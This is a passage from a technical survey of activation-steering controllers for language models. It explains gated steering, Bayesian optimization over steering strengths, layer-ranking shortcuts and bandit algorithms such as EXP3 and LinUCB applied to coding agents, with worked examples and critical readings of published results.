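Designers can recover some of this control. They can fix the length of the generated vector, which limits how strongly the controller steers the model. They can also find the mixture of named vectors closest to that vector and record what share of its squared length the mixture accounts for. If the share is low, the named vectors leave most of the vector unexplained, and the system could refuse to apply it.

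### A small controller for personal values

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines free vectors with a narrow input. A network with 0.9 million parameters first compresses a person's survey answers into 32 numbers. The controller has 2.4 million parameters, about 0.03% as many as the target, a frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It turns the 32 numbers into one steering vector of length 1 and adds it at layer 10 of the target. The training label is the person's answer to a further question.

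In the main test, the steered model predicted the answers of 848 new respondents to the World Values Survey. It was right 64.9% of the time with the respondent's own vector, 63.3% with a vector for the average person, and 62.6% with another respondent's vector. Putting all of a person's known answers (about 130) in the prompt gave 62.3%. On the questions that divided people most, the respondent's own vector and the prompt did about equally well, at 55.5% and 55.2%.

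The network that compresses the survey answers has a decoder that can predict the same held-out answers without the large model, and it was right 78.9% of the time. Using the individual's data instead of the average person's raised the decoder's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points but the steered model's by only 1.6. A single vector at one layer evidently passed on little of what the small network had extracted. On a second survey, called PrimeX, both the small network and the steered model were roughly 63% accurate.

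The vectors were easier to interpret than HyperSteer's. Their main direction of variation matched religious traditionalism, and the steered model's placements of new respondents on that axis correlated with their real positions at 0.73. The 32-number input may help, because the vectors can vary only as those numbers do.

Steering also made some correct answers wrong. On PrimeX, it raised accuracy by 11.2 points where the person disagreed with the majority, but lowered it by 3.7 points where the person agreed. Since agreement was more common, the net gain was only 2 points. Xu and colleagues suggest detecting when steering is likely to hurt and not applying it in those cases.

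### Deciding when not to steer

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a controller for exactly that decision. They object that the controller in *Guiding Giants* applies one strength to a whole input, although often only part of a text needs changing. Their method adds a gate g, a number between 0 and 1, at each steered layer and token:

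h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering. If T adds αv to h, the formula becomes h′ = h + g(h) · α · v, so the gate multiplies the steering strength α.

Each gate is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers converted into a probability. The training set has 32 toxic sentences, labelled 1, and 32 neutral ones, labelled 0. Because the labels apply to whole sentences, the gate is trained on each sentence's average activation. Once trained, it scores tokens one at a time. With so few sentences and so many dimensions, a classifier could separate the two classes using chance differences between them. The researchers therefore reduce the activations to five principal components, which leaves six numbers to fit per layer.

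In tests on prompts designed to provoke toxic text, Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity rate was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with an ordinary contrastive vector and 9.8% with the same vector behind a gate. The gate barely changed the MMLU score (73.0% with it, 73.1% without). The gate also lowered toxicity on Qwen2.5-1.5B (from 13.7% to 8.6%) and Gemma-2-2B (from 4.5% to 3.5%). These figures use the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity within fixed limits on lost ability. CAST, an older method that makes a yes-or-no decision for each input, reduced toxicity to 11.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, with a slightly higher MMLU score of 74.3%.

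To show how the gate affects text, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. They gave it the start of a story about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering, the model switched to writing about computer code. With the gate, and at twice the overall strength, it continued the story. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided bananas but wrote nonsense about text files.

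The researchers also trained the gate and the steering together, with a loss that rewards moving toxic activations towards non-toxic ones. On its own, this loss drove every gate close to 1 because nothing penalised unnecessary steering, so they had to add a penalty for changing the neutral sentences. A gate that can't distinguish the classes outputs about 0.5 and therefore steers everything at half strength. Designers can avoid this by skipping layers where the classifier is inaccurate.

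### What the labels leave out

A class label identifies the kind of prompt, but not which intervention works best on it. The loss in *Guiding Giants* doesn't include the refusal direction or any text from the steered model, so replacing the direction with random numbers wouldn't change the controller's training or its final loss. Hegazy and colleagues had to choose α separately, by testing several values.

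Suppose steering at s = 1 adds 4 to the log odds of a refusal. Without steering, the log odds are −1 for one harmful prompt and −6 for another that is cleverly worded. Both prompts are labelled 1, so a controller that outputs 1 for both has zero loss. Steering then raises the log odds to 3 for the first prompt, a 95% chance of refusal, and to −2 for the second, a 12% chance. The controller can't learn from these labels to steer more strongly on the second prompt. Raising the label for every harmful prompt wouldn't solve this, because, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed, too much strength ruins the text.

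Text labels work better because the loss depends on what the steered model would write. But the controller learns to reproduce one example answer, so the loss penalizes equally good answers in different words. During training, the steered model also predicts each word from the example's earlier words rather than its own, so the loss can't show whether the model would start well and then fall into repetition.

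Labels can still give a controller a sensible start. *RISER* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. Researchers can also label interventions instead of prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that compares steered and unsteered activations across layers and tokens to predict whether the steering will succeed, before the model has written the full answer. Training such a classifier requires first trying many interventions and recording the result of each.

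## Searching for steering strengths with Bayesian optimization

Trial and error can show how strongly to steer, which a class label doesn't. A program picks a list of strengths, runs the steered target on some test questions, records one score and picks again. Each trial requires running a large model many times, and the score doesn't show which strength to change. Bayesian optimization is a method for this situation that fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses that model's predictions to choose the next one.

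### Predicting the score of an untried setting

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. For any list of strengths a, it gives a predicted score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar settings tend to get similar scores, and a covariance function sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Han and colleagues use

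C(a, a′) = s² · (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ρ)

Here d is the distance between the settings a and a′, s is the spread of scores expected before any trial, and ρ is a length scale. The program refits s and ρ as scores come in. After n trials with scores y, the predictions are

μ(a) = m + cᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(a) = s² − cᵀK⁻¹c

where m is the average score expected in advance, K is the table of covariances between every pair of tried settings, and c lists the covariances between a and each tried setting. If the same setting can score differently on two runs, the program adds the variance of that noise to the diagonal of K.

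After one trial at setting a₁ with score y₁, the formulas simplify to μ(a) = m + r(y₁ − m) and σ²(a) = s²(1 − r²), where r = C(a, a₁)/s² is the correlation between the two settings. In an invented example with a single steering vector, m = 0, s = 2 and ρ = 1, a trial at strength 1 scored 3. At strength 1.1, r is 0.992, so the predicted score is 2.98 with a standard deviation of 0.26. At strength 2, r is 0.524, so the predicted score is 1.57 with a standard deviation of 1.70.

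### Choosing the next trial

The program compares untried settings by their expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, f*, with a failure to beat it counting as zero:

EI(a) = (μ(a) − f*) · Φ(Z) + σ(a) · φ(Z), with Z = (μ(a) − f*) / σ(a)

Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z, and φ(Z) is the height of the bell curve at Z. In the example, f* is 3:

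| Strength | μ | σ | Z | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.98 | 0.26 | −0.10 | −0.02 × 0.46 + 0.26 × 0.40 = 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.70 | −0.84 | −1.43 × 0.20 + 1.70 × 0.28 = 0.19 |

Of these two, the program would try strength 2, although its predicted score is only about half as high. Strength 1.1 would almost certainly score close to 3 again, while strength 2 has about a 20% chance of beating 3, possibly by a wide margin. The program then adds the new score to its data, refits the Gaussian process, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. The setting with the best score becomes the controller.

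### Five strengths in 400 trials

Han and colleagues apply this method to their five personality vectors for reasoning tasks, and to a second basis of five vectors, for concepts such as fairness and sycophancy, for safety tasks. Each strength can range from −2 to 2, and the program adds the resulting mixture at every second layer from 8 to 24.

The search starts with 50 settings spread evenly over the range, and expected improvement picks the other 350. That makes 400 evaluations per random seed, compared with 100,000 for a grid of ten values per strength. Each evaluation uses the same 12 example questions, balanced between those that the unsteered target gets right and those it gets wrong. The score to maximize is

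J(a) = Σ_wrong [log p(y | x; a) − log p(y | x; 0)] − Σ_right [20 · flip + 10 · drop]

The first sum covers the questions the target originally got wrong and rewards any rise in the log probability of the correct answer y. The second covers the questions it got right. For each of these, flip is 1 if steering makes the answer wrong, and drop is 1 if the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrinks by more than a small tolerance. The penalties of 20 and 10 are the paper's example values.

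A right answer that becomes wrong has normally lost its lead too, so the penalties total 30. Correcting a wrong answer typically adds 1 to 3 to J. Han and colleagues chose the penalties so that no single gain can offset a loss of confidence elsewhere, but several gains together can. If six wrong answers each add 2 and one right answer loses some of its lead, J is 12 − 10 = 2, which is better than the 0 for no steering. If that right answer becomes wrong instead, J is 12 − 30 = −18.

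These penalties also make the score harder to predict. A Gaussian process with this covariance function models the score as changing smoothly, but a tiny change in one strength can lower J by 10 or 30.

### How large the gains are

Han and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.2% across nine tasks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. That is a relative gain. Dividing each gain by the unsteered score and averaging over all 27 combinations gives 7.8%, and giving the reasoning and safety tasks equal weight gives 8.2%. In percentage points the average gain is 4.6:

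| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Where a simpler method scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +13.1 | +5.1 | +3.2 | – |
| Social reasoning | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | Mistral (instruction prompt) |
| Arithmetic | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.7 | – |
| Logic | +4.7 | +0.2 | +1.0 | Qwen (single basis vector) |
| Letter counting | +4.1 | +1.7 | +1.4 | Mistral (mean difference) |
| Refusal | +5.3 | +8.0 | +29.5 | Llama (instruction prompt) |
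| Sycophancy | +11.7 | +3.3 | +2.7 | Qwen (mean difference), Mistral (single basis vector) |
| Hallucination | +6.0 | +0.9 | +7.8 | Qwen (instruction prompt), Mistral (single basis vector) |
| Bias | +1.8 | +2.0 | +3.2 | Mistral (mean difference) |

The gain in Mistral's refusal score accounts for almost a quarter of the total gain. Without it, the average gain is 3.7 points. The searched mixture raised Mistral's refusal score from 49.7% to 79.2%, but a short prompt telling the model to be a safe agent raised it to 75.9%. The refusal test is multiple choice, so it measures whether the model picks the safe answer, not whether it would refuse in its own words.

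A simpler method scored higher than the mixture in nine of the 27 combinations, five of them on Mistral, though one of the nine differences, Qwen's on logic, was only 0.1 points. The fairest comparison is with the single basis vector, because it uses the same vectors and 12 examples. This baseline tries each of the five vectors at four strengths, which takes 20 evaluations, and keeps the best. Its average gain was 1.8 points, so the other 380 evaluations and the freedom to mix vectors added about 2.8 points. The mixture was also more dependable, as the only method that beat the unsteered model in all 27 combinations.

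The chosen strengths are partly interpretable. On a coding task, the search raised conscientiousness and lowered openness, which suits work with one right answer. To reduce bias, it relied most on honesty and lowered fairness, which is hard to guess from the trait names. The best mixture for the same task also varied between models. The neuroticism label is misleading because the prompts behind that vector put calm and stability at the positive end, so a positive strength makes the target *less* neurotic.

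### Thirty features from a sparse autoencoder

In *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) search a larger basis of SAE features. In their main test, a model must keep a story realistic while the user tries to bring in magic or time travel. The model should work the user's idea into the story without accepting the magic or refusing to continue.

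To find relevant features, they have a language model rewrite stories so that each either follows or breaks the instruction. They add a keyword such as "realistic" at the end, where the model's attention can draw on the whole story, and read the SAE features at that word. They keep the 15 features that are most consistently active in stories that follow the instruction and the 15 most typical of stories that break it. The two groups are almost at right angles, so strengthening one isn't the same as weakening the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing both groups gave 86.0% compliance, compared with 76.7% for the first group alone and 78.9% for the second.

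Bayesian optimization then sets all 30 strengths. The reward adds 1 if the answer follows the instruction, subtracts 1 for an unnecessary refusal, and adds a quality score between 0 and 1. The target model grades its own answers during the search, which avoids the need for human labels but could reward settings that distort its judgement. GPT-4o graded the final results, so the reported gains weren't measured by self-grading. The search starts from 10 random settings and runs until it converges, but the paper doesn't report the total number of evaluations.

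| Share of answers that followed the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 34.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Same features, fixed strengths | 77.3% | 21.0% | 84.7% |
| Same features, CMA-ES | 78.0% | 41.3% | 86.7% |
| Same features, Bayesian optimization | 86.0% | 53.3% | 88.7% |

CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that samples a group of settings, keeps the better ones and samples again around them. Comparing fixed strengths with searched ones shows how much of the gain came from the features and how much from the search. On Gemma-2-9B, fixed strengths gave 54 of the 58 points gained, so nearly all of the gain came from picking good features. On Gemma-2-2B, fixed strengths gave no gain, so the whole improvement came from the search. On Llama, the edits reduced the share of normal requests that the model answered from 100% to 94.6%.

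### Learning the space before searching it

Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026), in *BOReFT*, search 64 numbers, and they train the directions specifically to make the search easier. Their intervention has the form

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R and W are tables with 64 rows and b is a list of 64 numbers. Training fixes R and W, and the search varies only b. The edit always applies to the same marker token in the same prompt, so h is the same every time and the formula reduces to h′ = h₀ + Rᵀb. This has the form h + Va, with the columns of Rᵀ as steering vectors and b as their strengths.

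Agarwal and colleagues search for a single high-scoring output, whereas the other searches look for a setting that works on many inputs. In their main test, the model has to find a hidden word, and the only feedback is how close each guess is to it in meaning. They trained the intervention on 3,072 words and their definitions, so that each word has a list b that makes a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model write that word. Extra loss terms keep these lists close together and encourage each to produce related words too. Bayesian optimization then searches the box that encloses the lists.

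The method searched for five hidden words outside the training set, from three starting points each, with 500 evaluations per run. It found the word in 8 of the 15 runs, and the best competing methods found it in 3. On a second task, designing molecules with high predicted activity on three proteins, the method had the highest average on only one protein, JNK3. It scored 0.370 there, against 0.356 for a method that shows the model its past attempts and asks for a better one. On another protein, DRD2, it scored 0.645 against 0.965.

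Agarwal and colleagues split the distance from the best possible score into two parts:

best possible − current = (best possible − best in the space) + (best in the space − current)

More evaluations can shrink only the second part, the gap between the current setting and the best one in the search space. If the best possible score is 1, the best in the space is 0.8 and the current setting scores 0.7, even a perfect search can raise the score by only 0.1. This split applies to any concept basis, where the first part is the loss from directions outside the basis's span.

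Their tests also show how much the shape of the space matters. On training and held-out words together, the full method succeeded in 14 of 30 runs, compared with 3 without the variational part of the training, which keeps the lists compact. Like HyperSteer's vectors, the 64 learned directions have no names.

### Using geometry to shorten the search

The activations used to build a steering vector also contain information about which layers it will work in. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, use this to narrow the search for the layer and strength at which to apply a single vector. For each concept, they compute 500 activation differences from five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions. They rank the layers by how closely those differences agree in direction, measured by average cosine similarity, and search only the top 15.

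They read the differences for this ranking at the last prompt token, but build the steering vector from averages over the answers. Vectors built this way steered better in their experiments. Ye and colleagues found the opposite, so the best place to read a vector probably depends on the set-up.

The optimizer is a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a form of Bayesian optimization that doesn't use a Gaussian process. It models which settings tend to score well and which tend to score badly, then tries settings more typical of the high-scoring group. On one 27-billion-parameter model, it needed about 15 trials on average to beat a fixed grid of 39 settings.

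Across 20 concepts and three models, limiting the search to 15 layers meant it needed 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score found. Each trial requires generating and grading 100 answers. The final score hardly changed on average. However, a practitioner doesn't know the best score until the search is over, so limiting the layers saves trials only if they set a smaller budget in advance.

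The restriction clearly hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. In most of these failures, the prompt activations agreed in different layers than the answer activations did. Robertson and colleagues can detect this mismatch before steering, and searching the top layers from both rankings reduced the failures from 8 to 4.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, rank layers by how well the positive and negative examples separate. They project every training activation onto the line through the two group averages, scaled so that the averages fall at +1 and −1. The discriminability index is then

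d′ = 2 / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

where var₊ and var₋ are the variances of the two groups along the line. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Computing it requires no further runs of the model, because the activations are already available.

A full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs. Using only the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs and saves 105, and using the top three takes 15 and saves 95. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut kept, across five behaviours and three models:

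| Where the vector comes from | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a written answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token, written answers | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a written answer | 33% | 90% |

Some losses are much larger than the medians. With vectors averaged over written answers, the three best-ranked layers raised Llama's survival-instinct score from 0.23 to 0.50, while the full sweep reached 0.76. The test sets are also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 written answers per behaviour.

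Both rankings narrow only the choice of layer. Hundia and colleagues still try all five strengths, and Robertson and colleagues search nine. According to Hundia and colleagues, the classifier in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* shortens the search over strengths but not over layers. Designers could also use d′ to pick layers for a search over mixtures, instead of fixing them by hand, as Han and colleagues did, although five vectors may not all work best at the same layers.

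The number of evaluations is a poor guide to total compute. Han and colleagues' 400 evaluations amount to 4,800 short questions, and the target only computes an answer's probability for each. Robertson and colleagues' 8.2 trials require 820 answers of up to 256 tokens, plus a second model to grade them.

### Limits of the search

The search gets harder as the number of vectors, k, grows. Two random settings between −2 and 2 are typically about 3.7 apart with five vectors and 8.9 apart with thirty. With a length scale of 1, as in the earlier example, the scores at settings 3.7 apart have a correlation below 0.01, so a trial at one gives almost no information about the other. The program can fit a longer length scale, but that improves predictions only if the score does change slowly.

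Zhao and colleagues saw performance rise from 10 features to 30 and then level off or fall slightly at 40. They suggest that large edits add noise, but the difficulty of searching over more features would have the same effect. Han and colleagues added a few less relevant vectors to the personality basis and found that four of Llama's five reasoning scores moved by less than 1.2 points. The fifth, logic, fell from 69.3% to 65.0% in one test and to 62.9% in another, the latter below the unsteered score of 64.6%. The 64 numbers in *BOReFT* are manageable to search because training shaped the space around them. A designer who starts from ready-made concept vectors can't rely on such training.

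A search can also overfit a small set of examples. Suppose the program tried 400 useless settings, and the model answered 12 two-option questions at random under each one. About eight settings would get at least ten right by luck, and the program would pick one of those. Results from real settings are less independent than this, and the penalties in J rule out many lucky ones, but J only measures harm on the same 12 questions.

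An experiment by Han and colleagues may show this. When they used the safety vectors for reasoning tasks, Llama's score fell from 72.3% to 69.5% on social reasoning and from 59.6% to 57.6% on arithmetic. Setting every strength to zero would have avoided both losses. Either the chosen settings looked better on the 12 examples than they were, or the search never tried anything close to no steering. Designers can guard against both problems by holding some labelled questions out of the search and using them to compare the best few settings and no steering.

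Finally, the search produces a fixed-setting controller, so it steers the target as strongly on questions the target would have got right as on those it would have got wrong. Unlike a bandit algorithm, it can't change its choices partway through a task. It also affects text unrelated to the task. The settings Han and colleagues found lowered accuracy on five grammar tests by an average of 2.4%.

Robertson and colleagues found that, on average, 42% of the variation in the direction of their activation differences came from the question alone, which a fixed direction cannot adjust to, and only 16% came from the wording of the contrasting prompts. Concepts whose direction changed more from question to question tended to need more trials and reach lower scores, and reweighting or removing prompts did not help. For those concepts, searching longer for a single setting would bring little improvement.

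## Choosing among steering policies with bandit algorithms

A bandit algorithm learns while the target model works, whereas Bayesian optimization finishes its search before anyone uses the controller. The bandit algorithm picks one of several steering policies, observes how the task turns out, and uses the result in later choices. A bad trial therefore makes a task fail as well as using up computing time.

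Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes a gambler who faces K machines, pulls one arm per round, and learns only what that arm paid. In steering, each arm is a policy, and the reward might be 1 if the target model solves a task and 0 if it fails.

The difficulty is to balance exploiting the option that has given the highest reward so far against exploring others that may give more later (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). Suppose policy A solves its first task and policy B fails its first. A learner that always picks the policy with the higher success rate so far will never try B again, even if B would solve 80% of later tasks and A only 50%.

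A learner's regret is the total reward of the best single arm, known only in hindsight, minus the learner's own total. If the best policy would have solved 310 of 500 tasks and the learner solved 295, its regret is 15. Regret can be negative, because a learner that switches between arms at the right moments can earn more than any single arm.

### EXP3

Auer and colleagues' algorithm, EXP3, gives each arm a weight w, starting at 1, and draws an arm at random with probabilities

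pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K

The number γ, between 0 and 1, guarantees every arm some exploration. When the chosen arm i pays x, the algorithm divides the payment by the arm's probability and updates that arm's weight:

x̂ᵢ = x / pᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(γ · x̂ᵢ / K)

For example, with four steering policies and γ = 0.2, all weights start at 1, so each policy has a probability of 0.25. The algorithm draws the second policy and the target solves the task, so x = 1 and x̂₂ = 1/0.25 = 4. The second weight becomes exp(0.2 × 4/4) = 1.22. The second policy's probability rises to 0.8 × 1.22/4.22 + 0.05 = 0.281, and each of the others falls to 0.240.

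The division corrects for how rarely the algorithm tries an arm. An arm with a probability of 0.1 gets a credit of 10 for each success, but the algorithm draws it only about once in ten rounds, so its expected credit per round equals its success rate. The division also adds noise, because rarely drawn arms receive large credits at long intervals.

With γ tuned to the number of rounds T, Auer and colleagues prove that EXP3's expected regret is at most 2.63 · √(T · K · ln K). For eight arms, this bound is about 240 tasks out of 500 (48%), or 2,400 out of 50,000 (4.8%). Real losses are usually smaller, but the bound is informative only for long runs. It holds even if no arm has a stable success rate, provided that the reward of every arm in every round is settled before play begins.

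### Reading a context first

EXP3 chooses without looking at the task. A contextual bandit first receives a list of numbers x that describes the current case. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed LinUCB to choose stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. In a test on more than 33 million recorded events, it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without context. It picks the arm a with the highest value of

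θ̂ₐᵀx + α · √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted reward, a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α. The matrix Aₐ is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all earlier rounds in which the algorithm chose arm a. The vector bₐ is the sum of the contexts from those rounds, each multiplied by its reward, and the weights are θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ.

Suppose x is just the number 1. Policy P has solved 10 of 24 tasks, so its A is 25, its predicted reward is 10/25 = 0.4 and its bonus is α/5. Policy Q has solved 1 of 3, so its A is 4, its predicted reward is 1/4 = 0.25 and its bonus is α/2. The algorithm chooses Q when α = 1, by 0.75 to 0.6, although Q's predicted reward is lower, and chooses P when α = 0.25, by 0.45 to 0.375.

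If x contains the target's activations, LinUCB becomes a controller that reads activations and learns from rewards instead of labels. Most published uses of contextual bandits are similar to this but not the same. *Verify then Steer* (2026) uses LinUCB to correct an agent that follows written directions through a building. A separate verifier supplies the reward, so the bandit learns which corrections earn high rewards from the verifier, which may not be the ones that get the agent to its goal.

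*QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025) uses bandit algorithms to choose among five ways of rewriting a question before a language model answers it. The contextual versions base this choice on 17 yes-or-no features of the question, such as whether it contains a negation. The best contextual version beat unrewritten questions 87.5% of the time, and removing the features lowered this to 81.7%. Some rewrites did worse than no rewriting when applied to every question. The experiment changes prompts, not activations, but it supports the general case for matching the intervention to the input.

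### TACT, the method underneath

Luan and colleagues apply bandits to activation steering. Each arm is a version of TACT, a method for coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run tests over many turns. *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targets overthinking, in which an agent keeps reasoning about information it already has, and overacting, in which it issues commands without taking in what earlier ones returned.

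Sui and colleagues labelled steps from agents' records as overthinking, overacting or calibrated, and found one direction in activation space for overthinking and another for overacting. A step with either habit scored higher along that habit's direction than a calibrated step about 90% of the time. Their method, TACT, measures each new activation along both directions and pulls it back if it has drifted too far. This raised the average share of tasks solved across three benchmarks by 5.8 percentage points on Qwen3.5-27B.

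Unlike a fixed steering vector, a cap of this kind leaves most activations alone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) writes a one-sided cap along a direction v of length 1 as

h′ = h − max(0, vᵀh − τ) · v

Nothing changes below the threshold τ, and above it the steering strength equals the amount over τ. TACT-Cap limits drift to k standard deviations on either side of the average, so if k = 2, an activation 3 standard deviations out moves to 2. TACT-Gate multiplies this correction by λ, so λ = 0.5 moves the same activation to 2.5, λ = 1 moves it to 2, and λ = 2 overshoots to 1.

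Luan and colleagues first tested whether one λ suits every task. They tried five values on four bug reports from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The model solved the first task at every value and the second at none. It solved the third at three values and the fourth only at λ = 1.5. It solved at most two tasks with any single value, but would have solved three with the best value for each task.

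This is weak evidence that different tasks need different strengths. Agents' results vary from run to run, and each combination of task and value appears to have had only one run. If λ made no difference and every run had a 40% chance of solving a task, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be 92%. The pattern on the third task also looks like luck, since the agent solved it with λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 2.0 but not at 1.0 or 1.5.

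### Learning from one result per task

In the main experiment, the arms are eight values of k or eight values of λ. The controller may choose a different arm at every turn, but its only feedback is whether the whole task succeeded. To guide its choices before that outcome is known, Luan and colleagues compute a hint for each arm before each turn. They calculate where the arm would move the current activations and score, from 0 to 1, how well the result stays inside TACT's calibrated band, averaged over the steered layers.

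The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of a task, it draws one positive random number ξₖ for each arm k, from an exponential distribution.
2. At each turn, it adds up each arm's score from earlier tasks, its hints so far in this task and its current hint, which gets more weight as the task goes on. It converts these totals into probabilities pₖ.
3. It applies the arm with the smallest ξₖ/pₖ.
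4. When the task ends, it compares the task's reward with the sum of the hints for the arms it used. If it used one arm throughout, it divides the difference by the probability of that happening and adds the result to the arm's score. Every arm also keeps the hints it received.

The paper models the task's reward as a sum of turn rewards between 0 and 1, but does not specify how a pass or fail becomes such a sum. Suppose a pass earns 1 for every turn. An agent uses the third arm for all 20 turns of a task, the arm's hints add up to 14, and the chance of using it throughout was one in eight. If the task succeeds, the difference is 20 − 14 = 6 and the correction is 6 × 8 = 48, so the arm's score rises by 14 + 48 = 62. If it fails, the difference is −14, the correction is −112 and the score falls by 98. Over many draws the average change is 20 for a success and 0 for a failure, which are the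 true rewards. (On this scale, solving a 200-turn task counts ten times as much as solving a 20-turn one, so the highest total reward might not mean the most tasks solved.)

The algorithm keeps the same random numbers throughout a task because step 4 learns only from tasks that use a single arm. If it drew new numbers every turn, the chance of picking the same one of eight equally likely arms for 50 turns would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 44. When the numbers stay fixed, the choice changes only if the probabilities shift enough to change which ratio is smallest. Suppose two arms have ξ = 0.6 and 0.9. At probabilities of 50% each, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.8, so the algorithm picks the first arm. At 45% and 55%, the ratios are 1.33 and 1.64, so it picks the first arm again. Luan and colleagues prove that hints can shift any arm's probability by at most a fifth within a task, which ensures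 that at least two-thirds of tasks use one arm throughout.

### The regret bound

The regret guarantee has a leading term of order √(KV). K is the number of arms and V is the total squared error of the hints, with each task's errors multiplied by its length:

V = Σ (task length) × Σ (largest hint error at each turn)²

The regret term grows with the square root of the number of arms and in proportion to the size of the hint errors. Accurate hints help because step 4 then corrects a small difference, which stays small after the division. If the hints are useless, the term is no larger than a similar bound for EXP3. Luan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same feedback can improve on the order √(KV) in the worst case.

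A second term remains even when the hints are perfect. It depends on the number of arms and the longest allowed task, and grows only logarithmically with the number of turns. But its constants are so large that, with eight arms and a limit of 256 turns per task, the bound in the proof exceeds the total possible reward until about 72,000 turns, so it guarantees nothing for shorter runs. A regret bound also only limits how far the learner can fall behind the best fixed arm, and doesn't guarantee that the learner will beat it.

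### Results on coding tasks

Luan and colleagues steered 10 of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and tested their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with no steering, with the fixed settings that Sui and colleagues reported as best, and with a version of EXP3 that keeps the same arm throughout each task.

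| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55% | 28.1% | 25 |
| TACT-Cap, fixed | 62% | 32.6% | 29 |
| TACT-Cap, EXP3 | 62% | 31.5% | 28 |
| TACT-Cap, hints and task results | 65% | 34.8% | 31 |
| TACT-Gate, fixed | 57% | 30.3% | 27 |
| TACT-Gate, EXP3 | 58% | 27.0% | 24 |
| TACT-Gate, hints and task results | 63% | 32.6% | 29 |

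On Terminal-Bench, the adaptive caps solved 31 tasks, the fixed cap solved 29, and the model without steering solved 25. The two-task lead over the fixed cap is almost no evidence that adaptive caps are better. In the most favourable case, they solved the same 29 tasks and two others. If each task on which two methods differ is equally likely to favour either, a 2–0 split in one direction or the other happens half the time. The six-task lead over no steering is suggestive at best. A 6–0 split in either direction has a 3% probability by chance, but if the methods differed on ten tasks and split them 8–2, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 11%.

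The SWE-bench comparison may also have used only 100 tasks, not 500. All seven percentages are whole numbers, which would be unlikely with 500 tasks but is inevitable with 100. With 100 tasks, the method's lead over the fixed cap would be three tasks. The method did beat the fixed setting and EXP3 in all four comparisons, and its largest lead over a fixed setting was 6 points.

It is hard to attribute that lead to learning. The algorithm's formula for probabilities amounts to choosing them so that

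Gₖ + α/√pₖ + β/pₖ

is the same for every arm, where Gₖ is the arm's total from step 2. For SWE-bench, the published settings give β = 6 × 256 = 1,536 and a starting α of about 4,345. Suppose one arm's hint is 1 at every turn of the first task and all the others are 0. After 50 turns, its lead of 99 raises its probability from 12.5% to less than 12.6%. Or suppose one arm earns 0.1 more reward per turn than the others. After 25,000 turns, its expected lead of 2,500 raises its probability to about 14%. With these settings, the controller is close to picking an arm at random for each task and keeping it. A controller that does exactly that would be an informative baseline, but the experiment doesn't include one.

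Luan and colleagues' own simulations support the same conclusion. Their adaptive algorithm overtook this version of EXP3 only after about 50,000 turns, even though the best simulated arm was far ahead of the rest. The 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, limited to 128 turns each, allow at most 11,392 turns in total. After 100 million simulated turns, the adaptive algorithm's regret was 55,500, compared with 843,000 for EXP3. But in a shorter simulation of 10 million turns, the algorithm did almost as well with hints that were pure noise, so most of its advantage over EXP3 can't come from the hints.

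If the calibrated band is the same for every arm and centred on the average, the hints also never favour a looser cap, because a tighter cap always leaves the activations at least as far inside the band. This is a problem on tasks where the agent needs to think for longer than usual. Only task results can correct it, and they do so slowly.

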